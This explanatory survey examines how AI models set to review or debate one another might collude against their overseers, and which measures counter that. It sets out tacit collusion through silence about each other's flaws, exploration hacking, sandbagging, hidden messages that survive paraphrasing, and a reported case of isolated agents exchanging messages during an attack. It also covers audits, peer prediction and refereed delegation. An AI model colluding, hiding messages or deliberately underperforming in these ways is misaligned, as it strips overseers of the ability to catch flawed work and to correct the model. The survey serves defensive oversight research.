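Peer prediction is meant to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), Miller and colleagues showed in 2005 that this is possible if each person's payment depends on how well their report predicts the report of a randomly chosen peer. Everyone must share prior beliefs, and each person's observations must carry information about what the others observe. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, although there are other equilibria.

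The simplest scheme gives two reviewers 1 point each if they agree and nothing if they disagree. Suppose, using numbers from an example in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* by Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), that both reviewers find a piece of code sound 40% of the time, both find it faulty 30% of the time, and they differ the remaining 30%. If both report honestly, they score 0.70 points each on average. Neither can score higher by lying if the other is honest. For example, a reviewer that finds a fault and reports it has a 0.30/0.45, or about 67%, chance of agreeing with an honest partner.

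But they can earn more if both always answer "sound" without looking at the code. They then agree every time and earn 1 point, and their reports contain no information. This is called an uninformative equilibrium, and for years it was the main objection to peer prediction.

Shnayder and colleagues describe a fix by Dasgupta and Ghosh, who give each reviewer several independent tasks. Reviewers earn a point if they agree on a shared task, but lose a point if their answers to two unrelated tasks match. Honest reviewers in the example agree on a shared task with probability 0.70 and match on unrelated tasks with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, so they earn 0.70 − 0.505 = 0.195 points on average. Reviewers that always answer "sound" gain one point and lose one, so they score zero.

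Two weaknesses remain. Reviewers that both report the opposite of what they believe still earn 0.195 points, because reversing every answer leaves the pattern of agreement unchanged. Reviewers may also agree for a reason unrelated to quality. If half the programs are long and both reviewers call only the long ones faulty, they always agree on the shared task and agree half the time on unrelated tasks. They then earn 0.5 points, more than twice the honest reward. Two models with the same superficial habit could reach this result without planning to.

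Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to written answers from language models. It gives models three roles. A source answers a question, a target answers the same question, and an expert estimates how likely the target's answer is before and after reading the source's. The source's score is

log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

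If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 60%, the source scores log 3, or about 1.1. If it lowers the estimate from 20% to 10%, the source scores about −0.7. An answer that leaves the estimate unchanged scores 0. Qiu and colleagues show that honesty is an equilibrium when all the models share prior beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher score.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the model's lost accuracy, even though the expert model used in the scoring had only 135 million parameters. Using a judge with 7 billion parameters to choose the training answers worked less well.

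Peer prediction often worked better when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. Ordinary judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction could still separate honest from deceptive models over 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert depends more on the source because it cannot work out the answer itself, which makes a misleading source more harmful.

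This is an attractive property for supervising strong models, but single scores are not very reliable. The honest version outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models involved. Scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) but negatively in general knowledge (−0.56).

The guarantee also covers only a model that deceives alone. In one test with four copies of the same model, deceptive copies scored lower than honest ones when they were a minority, but higher when they made up at least half the group. A much weaker expert still favoured honesty when the group was evenly split, and gave mixed results when three of the four copies were deceptive. People who do not know how many of their models are untrustworthy therefore cannot tell from the scores alone which group is honest.

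*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) tested a related score based on how much information two models' responses share. The researchers measured how often the score ranked a pair of faithful responses above a pair containing a problematic one. Guessing would give 50%. After they altered the responses to mislead the evaluation, their preferred version of the score stayed above 70%, while ordinary model judges fell to between 54% and 67%. This is a useful improvement, but the score would still rank many pairs wrongly.

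### Untrusted monitoring and random audits

The other way to discourage agreement on something uninformative is to check some answers directly. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, considered students who grade one another's work while teaching assistants regrade a small sample. One simple scheme rewards a student for agreeing with the assistant when the work is regraded, and gives a fixed reward otherwise. Gao and colleagues proved that this scheme creates stronger incentives than many peer-prediction schemes that also use the assistants' grades, and needs fewer of those grades.

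Random checks can also help in untrusted monitoring, where published work treats collusion as the main weakness. People can guard against a reviewer that passes bad work, for whatever reason, by checking a random sample of what it passes as well as the items it flags as suspicious.

Suppose that people check 2% of the items a model has reviewed and always recognise a bad one. They catch any particular bad item only 2% of the time, but if the model has passed 100 bad items, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A model that repeatedly passes bad work will therefore probably be found out, and people can then recheck everything it has reviewed.

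At a line a second, one person could have read 2% of the lines in Bun's million-line rewrite in about five and a half hours, instead of the 280 needed to read them all. But people also miss faults, and if they recognised only half of the bad items they examined, their chance of catching at least one of the 100 would fall to about 63%.

An audit that finds no errors can still miss many bad items. Suppose a reviewer passes 5,000 items, and people check 100 of them and find nothing wrong. They can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3% of the items are bad, so nearly 150 bad items could remain. That may be acceptable in a low-stakes setting, because further audits will probably expose the problem.

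Audits give little protection against a single grave failure. With a 2% chance of detection, a model that weighed the penalty for being caught against the gain from succeeding would expect to lose only if the penalty were more than 49 times the gain. If the failure let the model escape correction, no later penalty would matter. To have even a 50% chance of catching one bad item before it did harm, people would have to check half of everything the reviewer passed.

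## Evidence on whether models set against each other would cooperate

Debate relies on a zero-sum game to prevent collusion, but the game is zero-sum only in reward, the score that training uses to adjust each model. A trained model's goals may concern something else, such as whether a flawed piece of code gets into use, so two models can share a goal for what happens after the debate even though they cannot both win it.

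### When both models gain from silence

Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, each submit code with a hidden flaw and then review each other's code. A model that exposes the other's flaw gains a point, and the other loses one. Suppose also that both want flawed code to get through, perhaps because it would weaken people's control over them, and that each surviving flaw is worth 0.6 points to each model.

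| What happens | Alice's reward | Bob's reward | Total value to Alice | Total value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay quiet | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Only Alice exposes a flaw | +1 | −1 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Only Bob exposes a flaw | −1 | +1 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Both expose a flaw | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the models meet only once, the game still works as intended. Whatever Bob does, Alice is 0.4 points better off if she exposes his flaw, and the same is true for Bob. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both then score 0, although they would have scored 1.2 each if both had stayed quiet.

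Repeated meetings change the result. Suppose that each model stays quiet until the other exposes a flaw, and from then on always exposes the other's flaws. Let δ be the weight a model gives to the next round relative to the present one. Staying quiet for ever is worth

1.2 + 1.2δ + 1.2δ² + … = 1.2/(1 − δ),

while exposing the other's flaw now is worth 1.6, with nothing afterwards. Staying quiet is at least as good if δ is 0.25 or more, so even fairly impatient models could keep up the arrangement. In general, if each surviving flaw is worth w points, cooperation needs

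δ ≥ (1 − w)/(1 + w).

A model that cares mostly about reward, with w = 0.1, would need a δ of about 0.82. If w is above 1, staying quiet is better even in a single round.

This calculation assumes that the models remember earlier rounds and do not know which round will be the last. If they knew, each would do best to expose the other in the last round, whatever had happened before. Neither could then be punished for exposing a flaw in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so the models would not collude in any of them.

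Training also discourages silence, because a model that occasionally exposes its partner is rewarded and learns to do so more often. This may be why, in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, training overrode instructions to give or defend wrong answers. But a model could avoid this through exploration hacking, in which it deliberately never exposes its partner during training, so there is nothing to reward. Training also would not prevent cooperation that begins after it ends.

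Copies of one model might cooperate even if they play the game only once. If each expects the other to reason exactly as it does, it can rule out the two outcomes in which they act differently. The remaining choice is whether both get 1.2 points or both get nothing.

### Drexler and Yudkowsky

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, disagree about whether highly capable systems would inevitably collude.

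Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that developers can choose conditions that make collusion difficult. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, interact repeatedly and can see what the others have done. Developers could instead use many systems with different knowledge, training and tasks, and restrict communication between them. They could also give fixed models one question at a time, so that no model has a history with the others. Much of this would be useful even without a risk of collusion, because varied critics find more mistakes. Collusion is also harder when one defector can ruin it, as when a single critic can alert people to a bad answer.

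In the example, asking single questions removes the repeated game, and training the models differently makes it less likely that both value the same flaw. Drexler claims only that some arrangements resist collusion, so describing one that fails does not refute him. He wants people who think collusion is inevitable to state the assumptions that would make it so in every arrangement.

Yudkowsky replies that designers are presumptuous to expect to outwit systems much more intelligent than themselves. If twenty such systems could all do better by cooperating, he expects them to find a way, perhaps one that nobody had thought of. Each could work out how the others think, then cooperate with those it expects to cooperate in return. He argues that people could not join the arrangement because they cannot read the systems' intentions well enough.

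Models can gain from colluding even if their goals differ. Suppose two models each have the goal of controlling the same resources, and people will shut both down unless they collude. If they collude and then toss a coin for the resources, each has an even chance of getting them instead of no chance. Only models with exactly opposite goals would have nothing to gain from cooperating, and Yudkowsky doubts that developers can produce such a pair with present training methods.

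He also objects that models can catch one another's deceptions only if they are good at thinking about deception and other minds. He would rather build a system that never thinks about either, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to. Using narrowly specialised systems would only partly address this objection, since at least the critics would need these abilities.

Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree partly about which systems to consider. Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asks how they could protect anyone from the stronger systems that would soon follow. Drexler thinks systems with limited tasks could still be excellent at engineering, planning and security testing, and that people could use them to build defences before stronger ones arrive.

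Drexler's case depends on real variety among the systems, which may be hard to get because frontier models learn from much of the same text and share many errors. He accepts that, for some purposes, people should treat several copies of a model as a single source of information.

In the discussion of *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a proposal by the researcher davidad, one contributor found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups of systems but agreed with Yudkowsky about unconstrained two-player games such as debate. The contributor expected the chance of collusion in such games to approach certainty as the models became superintelligent.

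The same contributor suggested giving models jobs in which they can affect only how quickly a program finds an answer. For example, some programs search through many options by discarding any they can prove are worse than the best one found so far. A model can suggest where to look first, but the program still has to prove that an option is worse before discarding it. Colluding models could slow the search down, but they could not easily make it return a wrong answer.

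### Pricing algorithms

The best-developed evidence on cooperation between current AI systems comes from economics. Rival sellers can keep prices high through tacit collusion if each expects the others to punish a price cut.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, describe it with a repeated game like the one above. Each seller sells a − bp + dp′ units, where p is its own price and p′ is its rival's. If a = 6, b = 2, d = 1 and there are no costs, the competitive price is 2 and the price that maximises joint profit is 3. Each seller earns 8 per round when both charge 2, and 9 when both charge 3. A seller that cuts its price to 2 while its rival stays at 3 earns 10. If a price cut leads both to charge 2 for ever afterwards, keeping the price at 3 pays only if

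δ ≥ (10 − 9)/(10 − 8) = 0.5.

Both sellers must meet this condition, so one impatient seller is enough to spoil the arrangement.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple algorithms could learn to collude. They simulated repeated price competition between sellers that used Q-learning, a method for learning by trial and error how much each action is worth in each situation. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. They punished price cuts for a limited time, then gradually returned to cooperating.

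Other learning algorithms often behave competitively. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven of them in every possible pairing, in a market where the cheaper seller got all the customers. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had settled at competitive prices. One algorithm kept prices close to the maximum when it played against itself.

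There is also evidence from the German petrol market, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied its effect on profit margins. They did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. A station might have adopted the software because its local market was changing. To separate the software's effect from the effect of those market changes, they used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict adoption by individual stations.

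Margins rose only at stations that had competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted the software. If the software had only helped stations understand their customers, stations without competitors should have benefited too. This suggests that the software weakened competition, although it doesn't show how.

### Language models that set prices

Language models can reach high prices much faster than Q-learning, because they do not have to learn the game from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each copy saw both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. They told each copy to maximise long-term profit, but did not tell it to cooperate or that its rival was a computer.

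The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices were above the competitive level with both. Prices were higher with the instructions that stressed profit a second time than with those that mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. With the instructions that stressed profit again, total profits were close to those of a monopoly.

GPT-4 found a nearly optimal price when it had no competitor, so incompetence does not explain the high prices well. To test whether fear of a price war was a cause, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices. In the original runs, it also tended to respond to a rival's price cut with lower prices over several rounds.

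Two years later, they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the instructions that stressed profit. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. The average price was 1.79, which is 71% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and the median was 1.72, which is 56% of the way.

Keppo and colleagues tested whether such cooperation would persist when the sellers differed. They used versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied the models' patience by instructing them to look more or less far ahead.

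| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted models | about 0% |
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient models, one with less access to its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One patient model and one Q-learning algorithm | 2% or 8% |
| Two patient models of different sizes | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
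| Five patient models | 3% |

The Q-learning algorithm gave 2% when the researchers stopped it from learning during the game and 8% when they let it continue.

These results fit much of Drexler's argument, since unequal information, different methods and larger groups all weakened cooperation. However, three models raised prices more than two did, so adding one more participant may not help. A difference in ability had almost no effect, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. Pairing a strong untrusted model with a weaker one is therefore not a reliable way to prevent cooperation.

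Patience may also be hard to control through instructions. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 sellers that earlier profit was better than later profit, but prices hardly changed. These sellers still had to consider profits over many rounds, which may explain why the effect was weaker than in Keppo and colleagues' experiments.

Cooperation may also depend on what the sellers can see and how often they act. Bichler and colleagues had language models compete against copies of themselves in the market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. When the copies set a price every round and saw the full history of both sellers' prices, they could keep prices high. In another version, each copy chose a mix of prices every 25 rounds after seeing only a summary of its own results, and prices moved towards the competitive level. The two versions differed in several ways, so it is unclear which difference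 led to the lower prices.

Different versions of the seller could still cooperate. In one pairing, a seller that saw the full history set a high price, and a seller that could not see its rival's prices learned to charge slightly less. The first seller occasionally cut its price to win customers, then raised it again. Both sellers kept their prices above cost.

Models can also cooperate by staying out of each other's way. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that models divided the market between them in a game in which firms choose how much of several products to make. Two reviewers could do something similar by each ignoring the kind of flaw the other wanted to keep.

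### How far pricing resembles supervision

Pricing and supervision both rely on competition between systems to protect people, but the systems may do better if they stop competing. The pricing studies show that models can reach such an arrangement without exchanging messages or being told to cooperate.

The pricing studies are much weaker evidence on whether models would have a reason to collude against their supervisors. In those studies, both sellers earned more profit when prices were higher, and their instructions told them to pursue profit. Two models in a debate cannot both earn more reward, so they would have a reason to collude only if they shared a goal outside the debate. The pricing studies do not test whether models share such a goal.

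Sellers also have advantages that reviewers may lack. They meet hundreds of times, see the results of each round and can raise prices a little at a time to test how a rival responds. A reviewer might see one piece of work and keep no memory of it. If it lets a flaw through, it may get no information about whether the other model detected this or will do the same in return. Developers can make cooperation harder by withholding this information.

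Other differences make supervision more vulnerable to collusion. The GPT-4 sellers did not know that they faced a copy of themselves, while a reviewer may recognise or be told that it is reading a copy's work. Partial collusion also matters more in supervision. A 3% rise in prices does customers limited harm, but a reviewer that colludes in only 3% of cases could let through the one serious flaw.

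### When one honest model is enough

People may not need to prevent all cooperation. In some settings, a judge can get the right answer if just one model is honest, even if nobody knows which one it is and all the others conspire. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum studied this for computations that a customer pays several servers to run, and called it refereed delegation.

Suppose that two servers run the same program for a trillion steps and report different results. The referee cannot rerun the program but can find where the two runs diverged:

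1. Each server computes a short fingerprint of its memory at any step the referee names. The method makes it practically impossible to find two different memories with the same fingerprint.
2. The referee asks both for the fingerprint at the halfway point. If the fingerprints match, the runs diverged later. Otherwise, they diverged earlier.
3. The referee keeps halving the range. After about 40 questions to each server, it has found a step before which the servers agree and after which they disagree.
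4. The referee asks for the few pieces of memory involved in that step, checks them against the fingerprint that both servers accepted, and carries out the step itself.

An honest server always wins such a dispute. With twenty servers, the referee settles disagreements between two servers at a time and removes the loser. After at most 19 disputes, every remaining server gives the same answer as the honest one. Nineteen conspirators therefore can't outvote the honest server, and they can't discredit it with false accusations because the referee checks the disputed step.

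Needing at least one model to be honest is a much weaker requirement than needing to trust a particular model. If each of twenty models independently had a 10% chance of being honest, the chance that at least one was honest would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But if they were all copies that shared the same goals, the chance would still be only 10%.

The honest server must also be able to do the computation, and the referee must be able to judge the disputed step. With software, the referee can do this because each step follows an exact rule. In a debate, however, an honest debater may be unable to find the disputed step in an obfuscated argument, and the judge may get that step wrong if it depends on human judgement.

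### When every model conspires

If no model is honest, a judge that cannot check the models' claims independently cannot do better than guess. Suppose the models claim last night's test of a program found no faults, and only they have the records. If the claim is true, they answer the judge's questions honestly. If it is false, they can invent records of a faultless test and give the same answers they would have given if it were true.

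The judge then sees the same transcript whether the claim is true or false. If the judge makes random choices, it sees the same transcripts with the same probabilities. Whatever rule it follows, it therefore accepts the claim with the same probability p in both cases. Completeness requires p to be close to 1, and soundness requires it to be close to 0. A judge that accepts 95% of true claims will also accept 95% of false ones. More models or longer questioning would not change this if all the models kept to the same story.

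The proofs about separated provers avoid this problem, even though every prover may be dishonest, because the judge has the formula and knows that the provers cannot communicate. But a judge who hears the false claim about last night's test has no information that rules it out.

Even a small independent check gives the judge something to work with. Suppose that it sometimes inspects the program itself, and that the inspection has a probability of at most a of turning up anything that would differ between the true and false cases. Otherwise it sees the same evidence and makes the same decision. Its probabilities of accepting a true claim and a false one can therefore differ by at most a:

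P(accept if true) − P(accept if false) ≤ a.

If a check has a 2% chance of revealing the difference between a true claim and a false one (a = 2%), a judge that accepts 95% of true claims must also accept at least 93% of false ones. To accept 95% of true claims and only 5% of false ones, the judge would need a check with at least a 90% chance of revealing the difference.

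## Tests of paraphrasing and other ways to block hidden messages

Two models may need to exchange information before they can collude. Developers control the software that carries text between the models, so they can read and change every message. But a review or debate only works if the models exchange some text.

### The prisoners' problem

In 1983, the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described a similar difficulty with a story about two prisoners who want to plan an escape. They can communicate only by letter, and the warden reads every letter and will not deliver one that seems to contain a secret. The prisoners therefore have to hide their plans in letters that look innocent. Simmons called this hidden means of communication a subliminal channel.

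It is harder to get a hidden message past a warden who rewrites prisoners' letters than past one who only reads them. During the Second World War, American postal censors sometimes rephrased telegrams in case the exact wording carried a hidden meaning. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied "is father dead or deceased?", which suggested that the original wording was a code.

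Developers who use one model to review another are in the warden's position, but they have the advantage of being able to restart the reviewer and show it several versions of the same text to see whether its verdict changes. However, they need the text to stay accurate and detailed, whereas a warden loses nothing if a letter arrives garbled.

### The 2023 test of paraphrasing

In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) measured how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. They wrote programs that used a language model to answer a question while hiding random bits in the answer. Another model paraphrased the answer, and a second program tried to recover the bits from the paraphrase. In most of the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the answers and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased them. The questions were 256 general requests and 254 mathematics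 problems.

After paraphrasing, answers almost always carried fewer than 2 bits of hidden information. Answers averaged about 750 to 1,300 bytes, depending on the model and the type of question, so 2 bits per answer is roughly 1.5 to 2.7 bits per kilobyte, which fits the paper's headline figure of at most 3. That figure also depends on the paraphraser seeing the original question and keeping only what helped to answer it, and on an evaluator penalising answers that looked abnormal.

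The result is an average, so it can be low even when a message occasionally gets through. Roger and Greenblatt's formula treats a message as arriving either intact or completely scrambled, and it counts a 30-bit message that survives one time in twenty as only about 1.2 bits.

Paraphrasing added about 5% to the cost of an answer, at 2023 prices, and about 50% to the waiting time. It reduced the quality of answers to general requests by 8%, as judged by GPT-4, but did little harm to performance on mathematics. Roger and Greenblatt expected larger losses where exact wording matters, as in poetry. They also warned that the method might fail if the best models became much more capable than the best one developers could trust to paraphrase.

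### What a few bits are worth

Roger and Greenblatt were mainly concerned that a model might hide its reasoning in its text. That would take a steady flow of information, and 3 bits per kilobyte is probably too little to be useful. Collusion may need much less, since a message such as "let this pass" takes only one bit. At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 2-kilobyte report could carry 6 bits, enough to pick out one of 2⁶ = 64 messages.

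More specific messages need more text. Pointing to one line in a million takes about 20 bits, which would require roughly 7 kilobytes of text at the same rate. Bun's million-line rewrite could carry about 90,000 hidden bits if its lines averaged 30 bytes and the 2023 rate held for code. That is about 11 kilobytes, or some 2,000 words of plain English. Roger and Greenblatt thought code might be harder to paraphrase than their test questions, so the true rate for code might be higher.

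A reviewer that shares the writer's goal can collude tacitly by recognising a flaw and letting it through without any signal from the writer. A paraphraser could prevent this only by removing the flaw, and developers with a paraphraser that could reliably find flaws would not need the reviewer. Blocking messages helps when the reviewer could not otherwise tell which flaws the writer wanted to protect.

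### A harder test in 2026

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, tested paraphrasing against a wider range of hidden signals. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent.) They trained a model to secretly convey an applicant's nationality in its summary of their loan application. The same model then had to accept or reject each application from the summary alone. The correct decision depended on nationality, and without knowing it a model could be right only about 70% of the time.

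The researchers tried two kinds of signal in the summary's layout, two in its wording and two in its meaning. A mild paraphraser used instructions adapted from earlier work by Roger, and an aggressive one was told to disrupt every possible signal. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| Where the signal was | No paraphrasing | Mild paraphrasing | Aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
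| Layout | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Wording | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

The mild paraphraser reduced only one of the six signals to the level of guessing. Neither paraphraser did much against signals carried by the meaning of the text, which even a perfect paraphraser would preserve by definition. This seriously limits paraphrasing as a tool for supervision, because a reviewer chooses what to report as well as how to word it.

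Aggressive paraphrasing also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, compared with 3% for mild paraphrasing, according to a model that checked them against the originals. One paraphrase changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount. When Anwar and colleagues paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no hidden signal, the share of bad applications that a model correctly rejected fell from 67% to 59%, because the paraphrases had blurred or dropped the figures that justified rejection. If a code reviewer's reports lost details in the same way, people might approve more bad code.

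These results also weaken a test from Roger's 2025 paper *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*. The test trained one copy of a base model (one that has had only its initial training) on another model's original notes and a second copy on paraphrased notes. The two copies scored similarly on mathematics problems, which suggested that the notes contained little hidden reasoning. Anthropic later used the method to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6. But Anwar and colleagues point out that the scores would also be similar if the notes did contain hidden reasoning and the paraphraser had failed to remove it.

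### Measuring a hidden message by its effects

Anwar and colleagues propose looking at what a text enables a model to do. They give it to the model that may be receiving hidden messages and to a trusted model of similar ability, called a sentinel, which does not know any code. If I is the improvement in a model's decisions when it sees the text, the steganographic gap is

Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel).

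In one experiment, researchers trained a model to track coin flips using code words. The model's notes raised its own accuracy by 52 percentage points, but they gave a model that had not learned the code only about 8% of that benefit.

They also trained a paraphraser to close this gap without changing the receiver's answers. It almost eliminated the gap by rewording the coded notes so that the sentinel could understand them, without deleting the information.

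This approach suits collusion better than counting bits does, because even one bit can produce a large gap if it changes an important decision. But the developers must already know the right answers on some relevant task, and the receiver could deliberately do badly on that task to hide what it had understood. The method can also miss a message that the receiver acts on only much later, and it would miss tacit collusion, which would leave no gap to measure.

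### Fixed formats, noise and separation

Restricting the form of the reviewer's answer is a stricter way to limit hidden messages. A reviewer that can reply only "pass", "unsure" or "fail" can convey at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A suspicion score from 0 to 100 allows up to 6.7 bits, slightly more than the paraphrased 2-kilobyte report. But with either format, people learn nothing about what is wrong with the work. Fixed formats can also apply to the work itself. Roger and Greenblatt suggest code standards that leave the writer fewer arbitrary choices, although these would also rule out some good solutions.

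Developers can also add noise by making some choices at random after the model has made its own. If a program reverses a yes-or-no choice with probability f, the most information that the choice can still carry is

1 + f log₂ f + (1 − f) log₂(1 − f) bits.

This is about 0.53 bits when f is 10%, 0.19 when f is 25% and 0 when f is 50%. Noise therefore blocks the hidden message fully only when it replaces the model's choice completely. Developers can accept that for choices that make no difference to the work, but not for the reviewer's verdict. Suppose an honest reviewer flags 90% of faulty code. If a program reversed a tenth of the reviewer's verdicts, that share would fall to 82%, and the program would also flag a tenth of the sound code the reviewer had passed.

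Withholding context from a reviewer makes collusion harder, but it also makes the reviewer miss some mistakes, such as code that works but does not do what the user asked for. A paraphraser, by contrast, has to know the question to tell which details are irrelevant.

With random pairing, the writer does not know which model will review its work. If a quarter of the available models would collude with it, one random reviewer would collude 25% of the time, and two chosen independently would both collude about 6% of the time. Random pairing requires several models that are good enough for the job, and it doesn't help if they are all copies with the same goals.

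Developers can also ask separate copies different questions, as in the clause-and-variable game, but fewer copies then examine each part of the work.

All of these measures assume that developers control every channel between the models. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) notes that models using software tools can also send signals through their actions and when they take them. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages around the time of their July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

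### Collusion-free protocols

Cryptographers have tried to prove that certain exchanges leave no room for hidden messages. Desmedt was interested in arms treaties that let each country have observation posts in the other. The posts send home messages with a mathematical proof that nobody has altered them. Simmons had shown that such a proof could conceal information, creating what is called a subliminal channel. Desmedt designed a system that provably had no subliminal channel.

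Ordinary secure protocols limit the harm that dishonest participants can do together, but they do not stop those participants from coordinating and can even make it easier. In an auction, for example, bidders may use random numbers to keep their bids private, and those numbers can also carry hidden messages. *Collusion-Free Protocols* (Lepinski, Micali and shelat, 2005) defined precisely what makes a protocol collusion-free and proved a first general result, under both physical and computational assumptions.

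Later cryptographers sent all messages through a mediator, who acts much like a paraphraser. They found a protocol of this kind for any joint computation. It prevents hidden communication if the mediator is honest, and still keeps the ordinary security guarantees if not.

These protocols would be hard to apply to a debate or a code review because, like the proofs about separated provers, they require an exact description of the computation. Blocking messages during an auction also would not stop bidders from colluding if they had agreed on their bids beforehand.

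### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A text can also influence a model trained on it even if it contains no deliberate message. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a model that it loved owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. After filtering out any reference to the trait, they trained a copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to the summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Number sequences from a misaligned model also passed on misalignment.

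Cloud and colleagues found the effect mainly when both models came from the same base model. They explain that if two models start from the same internal settings, training one to imitate the other's outputs tends to move all its settings toward the other's, including those unrelated to the text.

Traits can pass between models that don't share a base model, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found with small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They counted a trait as transferred when a trained model showed a stronger preference than any control model. This happened in 97% of runs when both models came from the same base, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the base models had different starting weights and saw their training data in a different order, it happened in 19% of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*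 (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also observed it when they trained the whole model.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether paraphrases could pass on a trait. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal, then had it paraphrase sentences about other subjects as faithfully as possible. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. Training another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the remaining text raised its preference for dolphins by 19 percentage points and for eagles by 11. Its preference for two other animals rose slightly, and its preference for owls did not change significantly. The preference for dolphins rose by 18 points even when the original sentences insulted dolphins.

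A filter that checks only meaning cannot catch this, because the meaning is unchanged. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each text and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. Both steps are sensible, but the tests may not reveal an untrusted model's goals. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes another defence, in which the training examples include the instruction that produces the trait. Developers would first have to know which trait to look for.

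Subliminal learning affects models that train on a text, so a reviewer that only reads the text is not at risk. The risk is greater in the chain of supervision, where one model's output may help train the next. A successor built on a new base model would probably pick up less than one built on the same base. The evidence on paraphrases comes from tests of harmless preferences in one small model, and nobody has shown that paraphrases would pass on a plan to collude.

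### Who does the paraphrasing

Roger and Greenblatt wanted the paraphraser to be too weak to read a hidden message and preserve it. But a weak model may also fail to understand the text. In a program, it may not know whether it can safely reorder two steps. Sometimes it understands the problem but cannot produce a substitute. It might suspect that a large prime number in encryption software carries a message but be unable to find another suitable prime. An evaluator could penalise text that is hard to paraphrase, but this would discourage some useful work.

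A strong untrusted model would lose less of the content when paraphrasing, but it might recognise a hidden message and deliberately keep it. Gisler and colleagues' results also suggest that it could leave traces of its own preferences in the text even when it paraphrases faithfully. A paraphraser from another developer may be safer than a copy of the model that wrote the text. When Anwar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 to write coded messages, other GPT-4.1 models were somewhat better at reading them than GPT-5 models, perhaps because related models interpret text in similar ways.

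Ordinary software could remove the layout signals that survived mild paraphrasing almost unchanged, by putting every document into the same layout. This does not require understanding the text, but it would not remove signals in the wording or meaning.

Developers could also test a paraphraser by planting messages and checking whether they survive. A colluding paraphraser might pass this test by removing the planted messages and keeping the real ones. Using two paraphrasers in turn would offer some protection, because the writer's signals in the wording would get through only if both failed to remove them. But each pass may damage the content. If aggressive paraphrasing damages 16% of documents each time, and the two paraphrasers err independently, only about 71% of documents would remain intact after both passes.

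## What each scheme still has to trust

A paraphraser is meant to protect people from untrusted models, but it may itself be an untrusted model. The other schemes have similar weak points, and how much these matter depends partly on what people want from the scheme.

### Reliable answers and aligned models

Some people want only answers they can rely on, such as a correct verdict on whether a piece of code is safe. Others want to use those answers to train a model whose goals match their own, but reliable answers do not guarantee that the trained model will have those goals.

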